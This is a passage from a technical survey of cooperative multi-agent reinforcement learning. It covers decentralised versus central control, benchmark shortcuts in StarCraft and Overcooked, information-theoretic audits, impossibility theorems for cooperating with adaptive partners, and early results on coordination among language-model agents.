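| IACC | Local | Centralised | 6.3% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| IAC | Local | Decentralised | 14.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| MAPPO | Local | Centralised | 7.4% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| IPPO | Local | Decentralised | 8.6% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

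The centralised critic helped most when one working component was enough, particularly when comparing IACC with IAC. IPPO did better than MAPPO when two components were needed. Central training therefore had no consistent advantage, which fits the trade-off between noise and ease of learning.

DCMAC's agents share all their information at deployment but choose their actions separately. In principle, each agent could work out the best joint action and carry out its own part, so together they could match the best central policy. Their costs were still 6.8 per cent higher when one component was enough, while the costs of IACC's agents, which had only local information, were 6.3 per cent higher. In this system, failures of learning can therefore produce a loss as large as the one seen in agents with local information. Bhustali and colleagues include DCMAC in their 10.3 per cent average for decentralised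 methods, and without it the average is 10.9 per cent.

Redundancy causes trouble, particularly for value factorisation, as in this simple game. Suppose two components have failed and repairing either is enough. Each repair loses the team 1 point, and leaving both broken loses it 10. If agent 2 repairs half the time, the team loses an average of 5.5 points when agent 1 does nothing and 1.5 when agent 1 repairs. Agent 2 faces the same averages. VDN, which adds the agents' scores, therefore has both agents repair, which loses 2 points when one repair would have lost only 1. When the system needs both components, the same reasoning does no harm because repairing both is correct.

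The best IACC policy for the system that needed one component was unusually easy to predict because its repairs followed a fixed schedule. Agent 1 repaired its component every five steps from step 7, and agent 2 did the same from step 4. Agents 3 and 4 did nothing because their components were expensive to maintain. Agents 1 and 2 had no access to a clock, but they also made no inspections, so each agent's belief about its component changed in a fixed way until the next repair, which kept the repairs regular. The near-optimal central policy cost less partly because it used inspections, which make later repairs depend on their results.

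The percentages depend on how good the central benchmark is. For the system that needed one component, the benchmark cost 50.41, but the planner's approximate lower bound on the best possible cost was 43.67, so the true gap between decentralised control and the best central control could be larger. The best simple inspection schedule that Bhustali and colleagues found cost 70.19, which is 39 per cent more than the benchmark. Even the worst decentralised method in the study did clearly better, costing 15 per cent more than the benchmark. The researchers could not measure the gap in large systems, where nobody can compute a near-optimal central policy.

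### When messages fail to arrive

Some robots can communicate most of the time but lose their connection behind metal shelving. In *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) study teams that may have full communication, none at all or anything in between, without knowing in advance which. Their method, MARO, uses central training to build a model that predicts the agents' observations from one step to the next. If a message doesn't arrive at deployment, the agent uses the model's estimate of the missing observation. Santos and colleagues report that MARO consistently outperformed the comparison methods on standard tasks and on new versions that make partial observability matter more.

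Predicting a missing observation is most useful when it follows from earlier ones. If a robot reported a moment ago that it was entering a corridor, a model can estimate where it is now. In the game where each agent guesses the other's random bit, no model can do better than chance. The team earns 10 if both messages arrive, 5 on average if only one does, and 0 on average if neither does.

Unreliable communication also makes agents harder for an outsider to predict. A robot may enter a corridor if it receives a message that the way is clear, but wait if the message is lost. To predict what it will do, an observer needs to know which messages arrived as well as what the robot has seen.

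## Do trained teams respond to what they observe?

Most of the experiments described so far measure a team's score on a benchmark, such as StarCraft combat, Hanabi or Overcooked. The agents in these tasks usually lack some information, but a high score does not by itself show that they have learned to cope without it, because a team can sometimes score well without using its observations at all. If a warehouse received the same orders in the same sequence every day, its robots could deliver every shelf by repeating one learned series of moves with their cameras off. Anyone who knew the time could predict their actions, but the robots would keep making the same moves even after a shelf had fallen into the corridor.

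### The Prediction Game

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* tests for this kind of shortcut with the Prediction Game. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose at that step. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The four agents share one reward, which increases with the accuracy of their predictions.

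The researchers trained recurrent agents, which have a memory, and feed-forward agents, which use only the latest observation. They also trained a blind version of each, which received no observations, not even of its own past actions. They then replaced two members of each trained team with agents that follow a fixed pattern, and measured the score again without further training:

| Agents | Own team | Two fixed partners |
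|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

When playing with their own teammates, blind feed-forward agents scored 93 per cent as much as recurrent agents that could see. They could do this because the agents also choose the actions their teammates have to predict. If one agent always picks the same action, the others can learn to predict it without looking. The agents that could see had learned similar habits, and their actions depended little on their observations or memory.

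Observations hardly helped agents when their partners changed. Recurrent agents scored 4.80 with observations and 4.57 without, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Every remaining agent with observations had at least one new partner as a neighbour and could watch what it did, but had not learned to use that information.

The result was different when two learning agents trained from the start with two partners that cycle through their actions, playing 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on from a random starting point. An agent that sees only the latest action can't tell whether such a partner is about to switch, so its best guess is a repeat, which is right two times in three. An agent with memory can count the repeats and predict the switch. Recurrent agents learned to do this well, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The actions of the agents that could see now depended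 much more on observations and memory. The networks could therefore learn to use what they saw, but training with partners that were also learning had rewarded this little.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about CTDE, because the agents were independent learners, each with its own critic. The paper leaves centralised critics to future work. Using them might not remove the shortcut, since an exact centralised critic gives the same average update as a decentralised one.

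### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

Researchers had already found a similar shortcut in one of the most popular benchmarks for CTDE. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 battles, as a standard test for teams with partial views. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. An agent sees everything within a radius of 9 and can shoot at enemies within a radius of 6. It can't tell whether an unseen teammate is far away or dead.

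Each battle always starts with the same units in the same arrangement. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that if a task's starting state and transitions involve no chance, some optimal joint policy uses only the step number and each agent's identity. Every battle would then unfold in the same way, so each agent could repeat the same actions each time. Such a policy is open-loop, while a policy that uses observations is closed-loop.

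To find out how close SMAC comes to this extreme, Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop agents with MAPPO. In several battles, including one between two identical armies of eight units, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. The researchers then tried QMIX on the battles that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved, and it learned some of those too. There were only four battles in which neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy. In one of them, six units have to hold a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

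The open-loop agents still had some information about their surroundings, however. According to the paper's appendix, they received a list of available actions at each step. An agent can attack an enemy only within shooting range, so the list revealed which enemies were that close.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a new network to reproduce a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the step number alone, with no information about the state or the observations. The network's typical error was between 5 and 10 per cent of the average estimate for most of a battle, and peaked at about 15 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop agents' victories, because the difference in value between a good action and a bad one may be smaller than the error.

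High win rates on SMAC still show that an algorithm can find difficult sequences of joint actions, such as having the whole army shoot one enemy at a time, so SMAC is useful for comparing learning algorithms. But for many of the battles, a high win rate is poor evidence that the agents would respond correctly if the enemy appeared somewhere else.

### The redesigned benchmark

Ellis and colleagues' revised benchmark, SMACv2, prevents agents from memorising a battle by randomising each army's units and starting positions. In some battles the armies start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents. Each type of unit also has its own sight and attack range, taken from the original game. After 10 million steps of training with several algorithms, open-loop agents had failed to learn a good policy in any of the new battles. Closed-loop agents won about half of the battles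 between equal armies, but very few when 20 units faced 23.

Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but it does not ensure that they need information that only their teammates have. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful if one agent sees something that matters for another agent's actions, and the other doesn't know it and can't work it out from its own observation. For example, one robot may have seen that a corridor is blocked when another is about to enter it from the far end. A fact that no robot can discover doesn't count, because the team can't use it. In SMAC, units can see farther than they can shoot and they start close together, so an agent usually sees most of what it needs.

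They therefore added a variant in which the first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For every other agent, a single random draw decides whether that enemy will be visible or stay hidden for the rest of the battle. The variant also removes the list of available actions, which would have given away the hidden enemies. When every draw succeeded, teams of six came close to solving some of the battles against five enemies. When every draw failed, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did little better when each draw had a 50 per cent chance of success. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, and the experiment does not show how well the best possible team would do. Still, standard CTDE methods did badly once each agent lacked information that a teammate had.

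Success on the main version of SMACv2 may be weak evidence of how agents handle what they can't see. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that agents with partial views performed about as well there as a MAPPO baseline that received the full state, which suggests that seeing everything brings little benefit.

Overcooked went through a similar revision. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained agents on a mixture of states, including ones they might reach with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that most failures with new partners in the original game came from inexperience with such states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. In OvercookedV2, which adds randomness and hidden information, wide experience of states was not enough for good coordination. An agent trained with unfamiliar partners may therefore have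 improved at the original Overcooked because those partners took it to more parts of the kitchen, without learning to infer what a partner intends.

### Six measures of what agents use

One way to find out whether agents need their observations is to remove the observations and retrain the agents. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested agents' performance and measured their behaviour in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They used both IPPO and MAPPO, so the audit covers centralised critics. They trained feed-forward and recurrent agents with each algorithm, with ten runs per configuration. In the original Overcooked, where every agent sees everything, they used only IPPO.

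Five of the six measures use mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces an observer's uncertainty about Y. If the observer already knows Z, this is

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

where H is entropy. Let o be an agent's latest observation, h its history before that observation, and a its next action. The six measures are:

- the memory gap, Δ = J(π_recurrent) − J(π_feed-forward), which is the difference in return between two runs with the same seed, task and algorithm;
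- observation–action relevance, I(o; a), which measures how much the latest observation reveals about the action;
- history–action relevance, I(h; a | o), which measures how much the history adds to that;
- private information flow from agent i to agent j, I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ), which measures how much agent i's information helps to predict agent j's action when the observer already has all of agent j's information;
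- action–action coupling, I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ), which measures how closely two simultaneous actions go together, given both agents' latest observations;
- directed action information, the average over an episode of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ), which measures how much agent i's past helps to predict what agent j does next.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time. The junction always looks the same, but a moment earlier the robot saw which side the requested shelf was on. The latest observation leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the turn and the history removes it, so history–action relevance is 1 bit. If a sign at the junction showed the way instead, observation–action relevance would be 1 bit and history–action relevance would be 0. The audit divides each information measure by the uncertainty that was there to be explained. History–action relevance, for instance,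 becomes

I(h; a | o) / H(a | o)

which is 1 for the robot that remembers the shelf.

With limited data, the estimated relationship between two unrelated things can be above 0. Tessera and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for each measure by shuffling each agent's actions within every episode, which breaks their connection with observations and teammates. A scenario passed the memory test if the memory gap was statistically significant and history–action relevance exceeded its baseline. It passed the tests of teammate information, synchronous coordination and temporal coordination if the corresponding measure exceeded its baseline for any agent under any training method. Because one agent under one method is enough for a pass, a fail is better evidence than a pass.

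### What the audit found

The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. MPE is a set of small tasks in which agents move around in two dimensions. SMAX is a faster re-creation of the StarCraft battles. In MaBrax, each agent controls some of the joints of one shared simulated robot.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory | Teammate information | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
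|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original battles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, revised battles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents needed memory to earn a high reward in 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the other 21, recurrent agents had no reliable advantage over agents that reacted only to the latest observation. Yet history–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37, so agents often carried information from the past with no measurable benefit.

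MPE was the only benchmark in which every scenario passed all four tests. In one of its three tasks, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the goal and sends short messages to a listener that can't see the goal. Memory raised the return by 14.84 in this task, more than in the other two. The speaker's past also helped predict the listener's next move more than one agent's past helped predict another's in the other tasks. When two agents could instead send each other richer messages that repeated the goal at every step, they relied much less on history, despite using the same training algorithm.

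The SMAX results seem to conflict with the finding that open-loop agents can win many StarCraft battles. Two of the largest memory gaps came from re-creations of battles that open-loop MAPPO agents had solved in the original benchmark. This may be because a recurrent network can count steps. An agent replaying a memorised sequence has to track its place in it, which a feed-forward agent without a clock can't do. SMAX also runs on different software, so its battles may be harder to memorise. In either case, an advantage from memory doesn't prove that agents use it to work out what they can't see.

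When memory gives no advantage, the result is also hard to interpret. In one layout of the original Overcooked, recurrent agents scored 220 points less than feed-forward ones. A recurrent network could ignore its memory and copy any feed-forward policy, so the loss must come from the difficulty of training, which may also hide a benefit from memory in other scenarios. Tessera and colleagues say that their algorithms failed to make good use of recurrent networks in Hanabi. *Remembering the Markov Property* reports a similar result for Hanabi, but its agents could see the whole discard pile and so had less to remember.

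*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* provides a cleaner test by limiting how many memory states each agent has. In Dec-Tiger, where agents must combine several unreliable sounds, its method scored −31.77 with one memory state and 27.63 with two. But simple reactive policies were enough in Box Pushing and Mars Rovers, two other long-established Dec-POMDP benchmarks. Like the audit, the paper concludes that the field needs benchmarks that require memory.

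### What the measures can't establish

The exact value of private information flow is 0 for every decentralised team whose agents randomise independently, including teams that coordinate very well. In such a team, agent j's action depends only on its own history, its latest observation and chance. An observer who already knows j's history and latest observation therefore cannot predict the action any better by learning what agent i has seen.

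The positive values in the audit can only come from approximation. Tessera and colleagues represent a history by the network's internal memory or by a short window of recent steps, and estimate the information from a limited sample. Agent i's data can then help predict agent j's action by making up for details of agent j's own data that the estimate missed. The measure may still reflect real differences between tasks. One of the five layouts passed in the original Overcooked, which hides nothing, while nine of eleven passed in OvercookedV2, which deliberately hides information. But a pass doesn't show that an agent acted on information that only its teammate had, so the 26 passes are weak evidence that these benchmarks test meaningful partial observability.

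Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures describe the behaviour that IPPO and MAPPO produced, so a stronger algorithm might use memory in a task where these did not. They add that the estimates are less reliable for long histories and large sets of actions, and that the measures capture statistical dependence, not cause and effect. For example, two robots that follow the same timetable can have closely linked actions even if neither responds to the other.

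Depending on observations can also be a disadvantage. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to what feed-forward agents saw in two MPE tasks. Performance fell more in the task where the agents' actions depended more on their observations. An agent that ignores its sensors is unaffected when they fail, but it can't respond to changes they would have revealed. The comparison covered only two tasks, so it illustrates this trade-off but doesn't show how common it is.

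### How to read a published score

A high benchmark score is good evidence of how much reward a team will earn in the same task with the same members. It is evidence that the agents can handle hidden information only if a team that couldn't would score lower, and many papers don't report that comparison. In several of the original StarCraft battles, an open-loop team, whose agents ignore their observations, could do nearly as well as possible. In 21 of the 37 audited scenarios, agents that react only to the latest observation did about as well as agents with memory, at least with the algorithms tested.

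The evidence is stronger when an experiment removes information and the score falls. For example, when Yang and colleagues switched off an agent's predictions in Burrito, the score dropped, which shows that the agent was using its estimates of what it couldn't see. In the StarCraft variant with hidden enemies, hiding information from teammates also lowered win rates sharply. This shows that the information mattered, but also that the agents coped badly without it.

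Before deploying a fleet, an operator could run a similar check by training a second fleet in the same simulator, with each robot given only the step number and its own identity, and comparing how many deliveries the two fleets make. If they do equally well, the first fleet's deliveries provide no evidence that its robots respond to what they see. The operator could then vary the orders and starting positions until the second fleet fails, then retrain and test the first fleet under those conditions.

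## Can an agent be sure of cooperating with partners that keep adapting?

An agent that responds to what it observes could learn an unfamiliar partner's convention. If the partner's policy stays fixed, the agent can try different actions and settle on the one that works best. This becomes harder when the partner is also learning, because each trial can change the behaviour the agent is trying to learn. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed with every such partner. This is true even if the partner would cooperate fully with an agent that made the right choice and kept to it.

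### One wrong move

In their first example, Alice and Bob play the same game for an unlimited number of rounds. In each round they choose at the same time and then see each other's choice. Alice's payoffs are:

| Alice \ Bob | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B3 is a safe choice for Bob, since it leads to a payoff of 1 whatever Alice does. Suppose Bob plays B1 as long as Alice plays A1, but switches to B3 for good if she ever plays A2. Alice can then earn 2 in every round by always playing A1. But Bob might instead play B2 until Alice plays A1, then B3 for good. Game theorists call both strategies grim triggers.

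Alice doesn't know which Bob she has and must make her first move before seeing any of his. Whatever she plays, one of the two possible Bobs would switch to B3 permanently. If p is the probability that she opens with A1, her long-run average is at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p with the Bob who wants A1, and at most 2 − p with the Bob who wants A2. These limits add up to 3, so no strategy can earn 2 against both. The best she can guarantee is 1.5, by tossing a fair coin to choose between A1 and A2 before the first round and then repeating that action.

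### Regret when the partner reacts

Loftin and Oliehoek measure this loss as adaptive regret. Let V(π, φ) be Alice's long-run average payoff when she follows strategy π and Bob follows φ, and let E be a set of simple alternatives, such as always playing A1. Then

adaptive regret = max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

With the coin toss, Alice's adaptive regret is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for either Bob.

The more common measure, external regret, assumes that Bob would have made the same moves whatever Alice did. Suppose Alice opens with A2 but Bob wanted A1, so he plays B3 from then on. Both of her actions earn 1 against B3, so her average external regret falls to 0, even though her opening move halved her payoff.

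External regret can also be high when players cooperate well. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 in every round. Each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because constant defection would have earned 1 per round if the other had kept cooperating. But the other player would have retaliated, and when the calculation includes this, a player could have gained at most 0.4 over the entire game, by defecting in the last round.

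### Partners that forgive mistakes

Loftin and Oliehoek think someone might reasonably switch to a safe action after a bad start, although a grim trigger may seem an unlikely strategy for a cooperative partner. To exclude such cases, they consider partners that always let Alice recover.

A partner is flexible if Alice can test each alternative in a limited time, whatever has happened before. For every alternative e there must be a long-run value μ, such that if Alice follows e for s rounds,

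E[ | average payoff over the s rounds − μ | ] ≤ c / sʳ

The constants c and r must be the same for every history, and r must be above ¼. With c = 1 and r = ½, for example, 100 rounds are enough to reduce the expected error to 0.1. The strategic experts algorithm, which Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo published in 2003, guarantees no adaptive regret with flexible partners. It tests the alternatives over longer and longer periods.

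However, some ordinary learning rules are not flexible. In fictitious play, which dates from the early 1950s, Bob counts how often Alice has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Suppose they share the payoffs in the table and Alice has played A1 for 1,000 rounds. If she then switches to A2, Bob will keep playing B1 for about another 1,000 rounds, because A1 is still her more frequent choice. She earns 0 in those rounds, although A2 would eventually earn 2 per round. After a million rounds of A1, the same test would take about a million rounds, so no fixed trial length is long enough for every history.

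Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if, after any history, Alice would earn a long-run average of μ by committing to e for ever. The partner may take any amount of time to adapt. Fictitious play meets this condition for fixed actions in every fully cooperative game with finitely many actions, but grim triggers do not.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem uses the lever game with N actions, repeated without end. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0. If N is at least 3, then for any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended partner with which

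adaptive regret ≥ ½ · [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

where δ can be any small positive number. Leaving out δ, the bound is 0.06 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. With ten actions, Alice would therefore average at most about 0.68 with a partner who would have matched her in almost every round if she had committed to the right action.

The proof constructs a Bob who exploits the way Alice learns. Suppose first that her algorithm always settles on one action eventually. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he takes the action she was least likely to settle on and matches it whenever she has just played it, and otherwise continues at random. With ten actions, the probability that she settled on that action is at most 0.1, and random matches add at most another 0.1 to her average. Her regret is therefore at least 0.8 minus a small δ.

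If Alice instead never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with each new action. He plays at random for that long and would match her only afterwards. She nearly always moves on first, so she sees only random play and averages about 0.1, although any action would have earned her 1 in the long run if she had kept playing it. Extending her trials from 100 rounds to 1,000 does not help, because Bob extends his random play too.

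Whether an algorithm ever settles could also depend on chance. Each of these Bobs then succeeds only part of the time, so the general bound for ten actions is 0.32 rather than 0.8.

### What the theorem covers

Only Bob's strategy is hidden in this game. There is no changing state, both players see every move, and Alice knows all the payoffs, so the failure doesn't come from partial observation. Access to the state and the joint history in training would not prevent it, because Alice couldn't learn from either how an outside partner will react.

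The result describes the worst case over an infinite number of rounds. Bob's strategy depends on complete knowledge of Alice's algorithm, and the theorem does not estimate how often real partners behave like him. If Alice's algorithm leaves it to chance whether to settle, a computer may not be able to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. An algorithm that is certain to keep exploring, such as the strategic experts algorithm, cannot do this, because Bob can predict its next switch by simulation.

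A more lenient measure does not solve the problem either. Loftin and Oliehoek compare Alice's payoff with what each fixed action could still earn after the worst possible start. This lowers the standard from 2 to 1 for the grim-trigger Bobs. But with an open-ended partner, a bad start does not affect the long-run average, so the standard and the lower bound on regret stay the same.

### Partners with limited memory

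One way to restore a guarantee is to limit how long the past can influence the partner. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games with a changing state that both players can see. The partner, which may be hostile, reacts to the policies that the learner uses from one episode to the next. They measure policy regret, which, like adaptive regret, takes the partner's reactions into account. A is the learner's number of actions, S the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes:

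| What is known about the partner | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing; its memory is unlimited | Can grow in proportion to T |
| It remembers a fixed number of episodes | Can take exponentially many episodes in H to reduce |
| Its way of reacting also stays the same | Can grow in proportion to T until T reaches about A^(HS) |
| It also reacts similarly to similar policies | An algorithm can limit the growth to √T |

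With two actions, ten states and five steps, A^(HS) is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ episodes. Under the conditions in the last row, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the upper bound on average regret.

An agent's early mistake can have a lasting effect even on a partner with a short memory. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which Alice's partner, Bob, remembers only the previous round. In the second round, he either copies or reverses Alice's first move, depending on his own opening move. From the third round on, he repeats his own previous move, so the first round determines how he plays for the rest of the game. Bob can choose his opening so that, whatever Alice's strategy, he ends up repeating the move that is worse for her at least half the time. Earlier guarantees covered partners who react only to Alice's recent actions, but Bob also reacts to his own, which lets him carry information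 forward.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues require the influence of the past to fade. One of their conditions is that, for any two histories that agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history, divided by its probability after the other, must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)). Their simplest algorithm requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, so the partner can barely adapt. If it goes left half the time after one history, it can go left at most about 56 per cent of the time after another, even when the two histories have nothing in common (L = 0). The algorithm also controls a weaker kind of regret, based on changing one round at a time.

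Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions. Every player must have a memory of fixed length and choose every action with at least some minimum probability, and the partner's strategy must change slowly. A partner who copies Alice's last move but picks at random one time in ten would qualify. The random choices help because they eventually erase any information carried by the partner's own moves. For a given total amount of change in the strategies, the number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the average regret that Alice will accept, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. The random choices also limit how accurately anyone can predict the partner's next move.

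*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adds hidden information, so the learner has to work out which changes come from the environment and which are the partner's reactions. The paper also assumes that the partner has limited memory, because average regret can't fall to zero against a partner with unlimited memory.

### A known range of partners

Alice could instead start with a list of possible Bobs and a probability for each, and update the probabilities as she plays. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that this is difficult if Bob does the same, because Alice's list has to include a Bob with the right beliefs about her. Her strategy depends on her list, so each list depends on the other.

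*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents a more practical method, which groups the partner strategies seen in training into clusters and estimates during play which cluster best predicts the partner's actions. The partner can change strategy several times within an episode. If its strategy is entirely new, the method guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training, which may still be a poor result. For example, if every training partner kept left in corridors, the best response to the closest one is to keep left, which would block a new partner that keeps right.

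### Partners that adapt for a reason

The Bob in the impossibility proof gains nothing by making Alice wait. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling him out by assuming that a partner adapts only when this serves the shared goal. For example, Bob might use the simplest strategy among those that do best given his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure that she will always play A1, he has no reason to prepare a grim trigger, because always playing B1 is simpler and works as well. If he thinks A1 and A2 are equally likely, he has reason to adapt. Another option is to limit how many levels deep the players reason about each other. As of 2022, neither proposal had a learning guarantee.

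*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) turned the idea of a rational partner into a formal model, and asked whether one agent could learn to cooperate with every partner that fits it. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, extended the model to an existing population whose members already work well together. They play a game with a fixed number of rounds, and each has private preferences, called a type. The population is socially intelligent if its members have two properties:

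- consistency: with high probability, a member has low average external regret, whoever its partner is;
- compatibility: with high probability, any two members do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Members who are only consistent may settle on a poor equilibrium, and they have no reason to reveal their preferences. Loftin and colleagues prove that a newcomer may not learn to cooperate well with such a population even from unlimited records of it. Members who are only compatible may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, so a newcomer would have to imitate one of them perfectly.

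Even together, the two properties do not let a newcomer cooperate without data. Suppose members open with a handshake of k moves that reveals their types, then play an equilibrium agreed for those types. If the handshake is wrong, they fall back on a cautious learning rule. The handshake is a convention. With N actions, there are N²ᵏ possible combinations of two players' opening moves. If all are equally likely and the newcomer's records contain M of them, the handshake fails with probability

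(1 − 1/Nᵏ) · (1 − M/N²ᵏ)

With five actions and a handshake of three opening moves, there are 15,625 combinations. A newcomer without records fails 99.2 per cent of the time, and keeping the failure rate to at most 10 per cent requires records of about 14,050 combinations. Each further move in the handshake multiplies the total number of combinations by 25.

### Imitate, then commit

Loftin and colleagues also prove that a newcomer with enough records can cooperate without imitating the population for the whole game. It copies the members' behaviour for the first few rounds, until the pair's average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. It then commits to a fixed strategy, which may mix actions at random. It chooses this strategy so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much on average as it earned in the opening rounds. A consistent partner will earn almost as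 much as it would with that best reply, so the newcomer doesn't have to know how the partner learns.

The saving in data can be very large. If the newcomer has K recorded games and copies the first t rounds, the probabilities of its opening histories differ from those of a real member by at most

N^(2(t+1)) · (number of types) · t² · log K / K

With two actions and two types, about 610,000 games are enough to bring this down to 0.1 when t is 3. By the same formula, the number of games that would be enough to copy every round of a 20-round game is more than 10¹⁸. Fewer games might be enough in both cases. The theorem also assumes that members of the population normally reach good cooperation within the first t rounds.

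The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, which the newcomer tries to keep close to what the partner would earn in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for it. In a team with one shared reward, this also protects the team's reward. When interests differ, consistency can rule out useful behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players who copy each other's last move are not consistent, because they have high external regret, and two consistent players end up defecting.

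*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same theorem to assistants that work with people over long periods. It uses a hypothetical example to show why imitating people becomes less reliable over time. An assistant keeps allocating work unfairly, so the staff stop telling it about their personal constraints. Records of people working with one another may not include this situation, in which case the assistant would not have learned from them that it should ask.

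Prior agreement also matters when the partner wants to help the agent learn. In an assistance game, a person knows what they want and an assistant has to find out while helping. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents algorithms whose total regret grows only as √T over T rounds, the best possible rate. These algorithms require the person and the assistant to agree, before play begins, on a code that links the person's actions to policies for the assistant. Whether they could learn as fast without that agreement is an open question.

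## Do the findings hold for language-model agents?

In most of the earlier experiments, agents learned one task by playing it many thousands of times, often with the partners they would later work with. An agent built on a large language model usually starts a task without that practice. It reads a description of the situation and chooses what to do using what it learned from text and general training. When several copies of a model work together, developers often hard-code a role for each one, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Agents that run on different companies' models can also work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the programming tool Cursor, where such agents write code together.

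Agents that never trained together have had no chance to develop private conventions. They might even coordinate well with strangers, because models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing and could share its conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested how well they do on nine small tasks:

- a single round of Cat and Dog;
- ad-hoc conventions, which repeats a similar problem for ten rounds so that the players can reuse a signal that worked, and a harder version in which Alice presses a button without seeing which signal it sends;
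- Tiny Hanabi, in which two players each hold one of two cards and the first player's action can reveal a card, and a symmetrical version with two equally good conventions and a safe option worth 8;
- Narrow Tunnel, in which two agents have to swap ends through a gap with room for one;
- Brittle Bridge, in which both agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for more than one turn;
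- a matrix game and permuted levers, in which the players choose at the same time and earn points if their choices match.

### Agents that read the rules

A language-model agent fits the definition of a policy in a Dec-POMDP because it turns a local history into an action. Hayler and colleagues studied two kinds. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then names its next action. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program for both players before the game starts. In the prompts, Hayler and colleagues said that the partners would be independent and asked for policies that would work well with them.

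In Cat and Dog, Alice can secure 5 points by removing the wall, while a signal earns 10 or −10 depending on how Bob reads it. Text agents from different companies scored well below 5. In a smaller repeat with some newer models, pairs from different companies averaged 2.9 over 60 games.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they can fail by assuming opposite conventions. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither convention was better, but it tried for the 10 points and settled on "on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that "on" naturally meant dog.

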